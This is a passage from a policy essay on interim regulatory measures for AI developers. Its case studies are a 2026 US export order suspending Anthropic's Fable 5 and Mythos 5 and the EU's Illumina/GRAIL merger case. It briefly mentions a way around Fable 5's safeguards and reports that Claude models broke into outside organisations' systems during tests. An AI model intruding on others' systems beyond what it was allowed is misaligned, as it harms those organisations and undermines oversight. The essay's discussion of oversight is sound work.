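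The regulator should give the developer time to reply before fining it, because the developer may be the only party able to explain an odd log entry. The regulator cannot wait that long to stop a breach in progress. The implementing regulation sets no minimum reply period for interim measures, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a company a general right to be heard before officials act against it. EU merger law addresses this problem by letting the Commission impose provisional interim measures without hearing the companies first, if it hears them as soon as possible afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to shut off access within the hour, accept a written answer within a day, and let the order expire after a week unless it confirms the order after considering the answer.

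The developer needs to see the evidence to answer usefully. Under the EU rules, it cannot see the file until it receives preliminary findings, which come after any early interim measure. The regulator should therefore attach the relevant log entries to the order, leaving out anything that would identify a whistleblower.

If the breach lasted a day and has already ended, the regulator has nothing left to stop. It can secure the logs, extend the hold by a day, tighten its checks, and deal with the fine later.

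### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the US government went almost straight to the top of this ladder. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously after Amazon raised concerns about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around those safeguards.

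The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security notes that the government doesn't publish these letters and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline to comply at roughly 90 minutes. The order applied "until further notice", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). His stated concern was that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military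 intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic announced on June 12 that it was removing access to the models, while Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension to the following day. The order took effect immediately, so foreign nationals may have kept using the models for some hours afterward. A regulator that accepted that a worldwide service takes time to shut down would call this a technical lapse. To confirm that classification, it would need to know the time of the last request, including requests made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also offered Fable 5.

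The legal basis was doubtful. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules against diversion to foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The Harvard Law Review points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns users from a set list of countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued but, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, dropped the case once access returned. Because no court ruled, the next developer to receive such a letter won't know whether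 it is lawful.

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, including their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed restricted even though it had stronger safeguards, perhaps because it was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 was meant for a short list of partners. From then on, an inspector checking compliance would have had to compare Mythos 5's users with the annex.

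On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- proactively detect and address security risks
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
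- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic published a longer list of commitments. It promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assigned technical staff to help test them. It also said it would quickly notify officials of significant ways around its safeguards, provide computing for government research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

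Neither Anthropic's post nor Lutnick's conditions, as reporters and lawyers have described them, name anyone to check that the company keeps these promises. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested the safeguards before the withdrawal. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the detailed terms are undisclosed and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented Legion in the suit against the order, so it is not neutral, but the quoted wording supports its account.

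The commitment to "proactively detect and address security risks" is nearly impossible to breach on a particular day, so an inspector could hardly reach any finding except *cannot tell*. The duty to report malicious activity would be easy to check if the terms defined the activity and set a deadline. In the weeks after the withdrawal, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Whether this counted as a failure to address security risks depends on terms that outsiders haven't seen. Commerce does not appear to have published a finding. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an October analysis that Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, still lists the controls as lifted.

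A published standard would have helped both sides. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the government can already test models but has not stated which results lead to which restrictions. He describes one possible rule under which officials restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something new. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models found the same flaws would have been a strong defence under that rule. Under the other rule he describes, a dangerous ability is enough even if other models share it, so the same evidence would not matter. Hoefer accepts that a government may be unable to wait for certainty, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. This is a good argument for a quick order, but not for leaving the conditions for lifting it vague after eighteen days of talks.

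The order also shut out other governments' evaluators. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June and that the EU lost that access within days. A regulator that restricts a model by nationality should consider exempting foreign safety institutes, because excluding them leaves fewer people able to test whether the model is dangerous.

### Illumina and GRAIL

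An interim measure also fails if the regulator turns out to have had no power over the case. In September 2020, Illumina, an American genetics company, announced it would buy GRAIL, which was developing blood tests to detect cancer early. GRAIL had no turnover anywhere, so the deal was too small to trigger a merger review in the EU or any of its member states. The European Commission took the case anyway in April 2021, at the request of France and five other countries (*Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

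Illumina completed the purchase that August while the Commission was still investigating. In October, the Commission imposed interim measures, which could last at most twelve months. Illumina had to keep GRAIL separate and viable, the two could share almost no confidential information, and GRAIL had to prepare for a possible sale. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. A few weeks later, it replaced the interim measures with similar ones under a different legal provision, notifying the companies on October 31, three days before the old ones would have expired. In 2023, it fined Illumina about €432 million for completing the deal early and ordered it to dispose of GRAIL. Illumina spun GRAIL off as an independent company on June 24, 2024, keeping 14.5% of the shares.

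Ten weeks later, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission should not have reviewed the merger. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) explains that national authorities can't refer a merger to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The size thresholds exist so that companies can easily work out whether they need approval, and from whom. Three days after the judgment, the Commission withdrew all six of its remaining decisions, including the interim measures and the fine.

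Illumina did not get GRAIL back. EU decisions bind companies until a court annuls them, so Illumina had spent nearly three years under obligations that the Commission had no power to impose. It had challenged the interim measures in December 2021, but the lower court suspended that case until the dispute over jurisdiction ended, so no court examined the measures. American competition authorities had also fought the merger, so the Commission wasn't the only source of pressure. Still, the measures did what the Commission wanted by keeping GRAIL able to become independent again.

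The Commission could face the same problem with AI. If a court ruled that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing, an interim measure on that model would probably be struck down too, and so might any fine for ignoring it. The export controls on Anthropic could have failed in the same way if a judge had agreed that remote access isn't an export. A regulator whose jurisdiction is in doubt should also ask the developer for a signed contract or a promise to a court, with a clause keeping it in force if the regulator's other powers fail. Developers will resist that clause, and some will agree to it only for a few weeks. The regulator should also seek an early ruling on jurisdiction, before the developer does something it can't reverse.

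### How a commitment should end

An interim commitment can simply lapse on its end date, but the regulator should confirm this in writing and state that the lapse is not a verdict on the model. The developer then signs its last compliance statement, and inspectors read the logs up to the final hour. Without this check, a developer could break its promise in the final days with little risk of being caught. The regulator should publish its finding within a couple of weeks, even if it cannot tell whether the developer complied.

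A regulator should have to give a reason for extending an interim restriction, because otherwise the developer bears the consequences of the agency's delays. The Commission had to adopt a new decision to keep Illumina and GRAIL apart after the first year, whereas Lutnick's "until further notice" put the whole burden of ending the restriction on Anthropic. A regulator that wants more time should name the unfinished test, estimate how long it will take and have a more senior official approve each further extension.

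*Conversion* means turning an interim promise into a lasting duty, as happened when X agreed to keep its restrictions on Grok's training data permanently. Terms written for a three-week hold are usually unsuitable for a duty that lasts three years. A list of twelve permitted customers would severely damage a product's business over that time, and no company will keep engineers on call indefinitely to answer inspectors within four hours. The regulator should keep only the clauses that address a risk the review confirmed, and decide for each one who will check it, how often and when it expires. None of these details is public for Anthropic's June conditions, which replaced a restriction with open-ended duties.

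The regulator will also hold the developer's logs, disk images and interview notes. The developer will want them back because every copy is a security risk, but the regulator may need them for a fine or an appeal years later. A neutral custodian can store an encrypted copy while the regulator keeps only its hash. The regulator can delete its own copies of customer data and of trade secrets it didn't rely on, and keep its findings and the signed lists from each visit. The commitment should also limit how the regulator may use the evidence. Under the EU rules, a developer that sees documents from the Commission's file may use them only for that case and related court proceedings. A similar limit on the regulator would make developers less afraid of what another agency might do with their records.

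On the last day, the developer should close the inspectors' accounts, end any live data feed and collect the laptops of evaluators whose work is over. A forgotten read-only account on a job scheduler could help a thief. The developer should keep automatic deletion off until the regulator confirms in writing that the custodian's copy is complete and readable.
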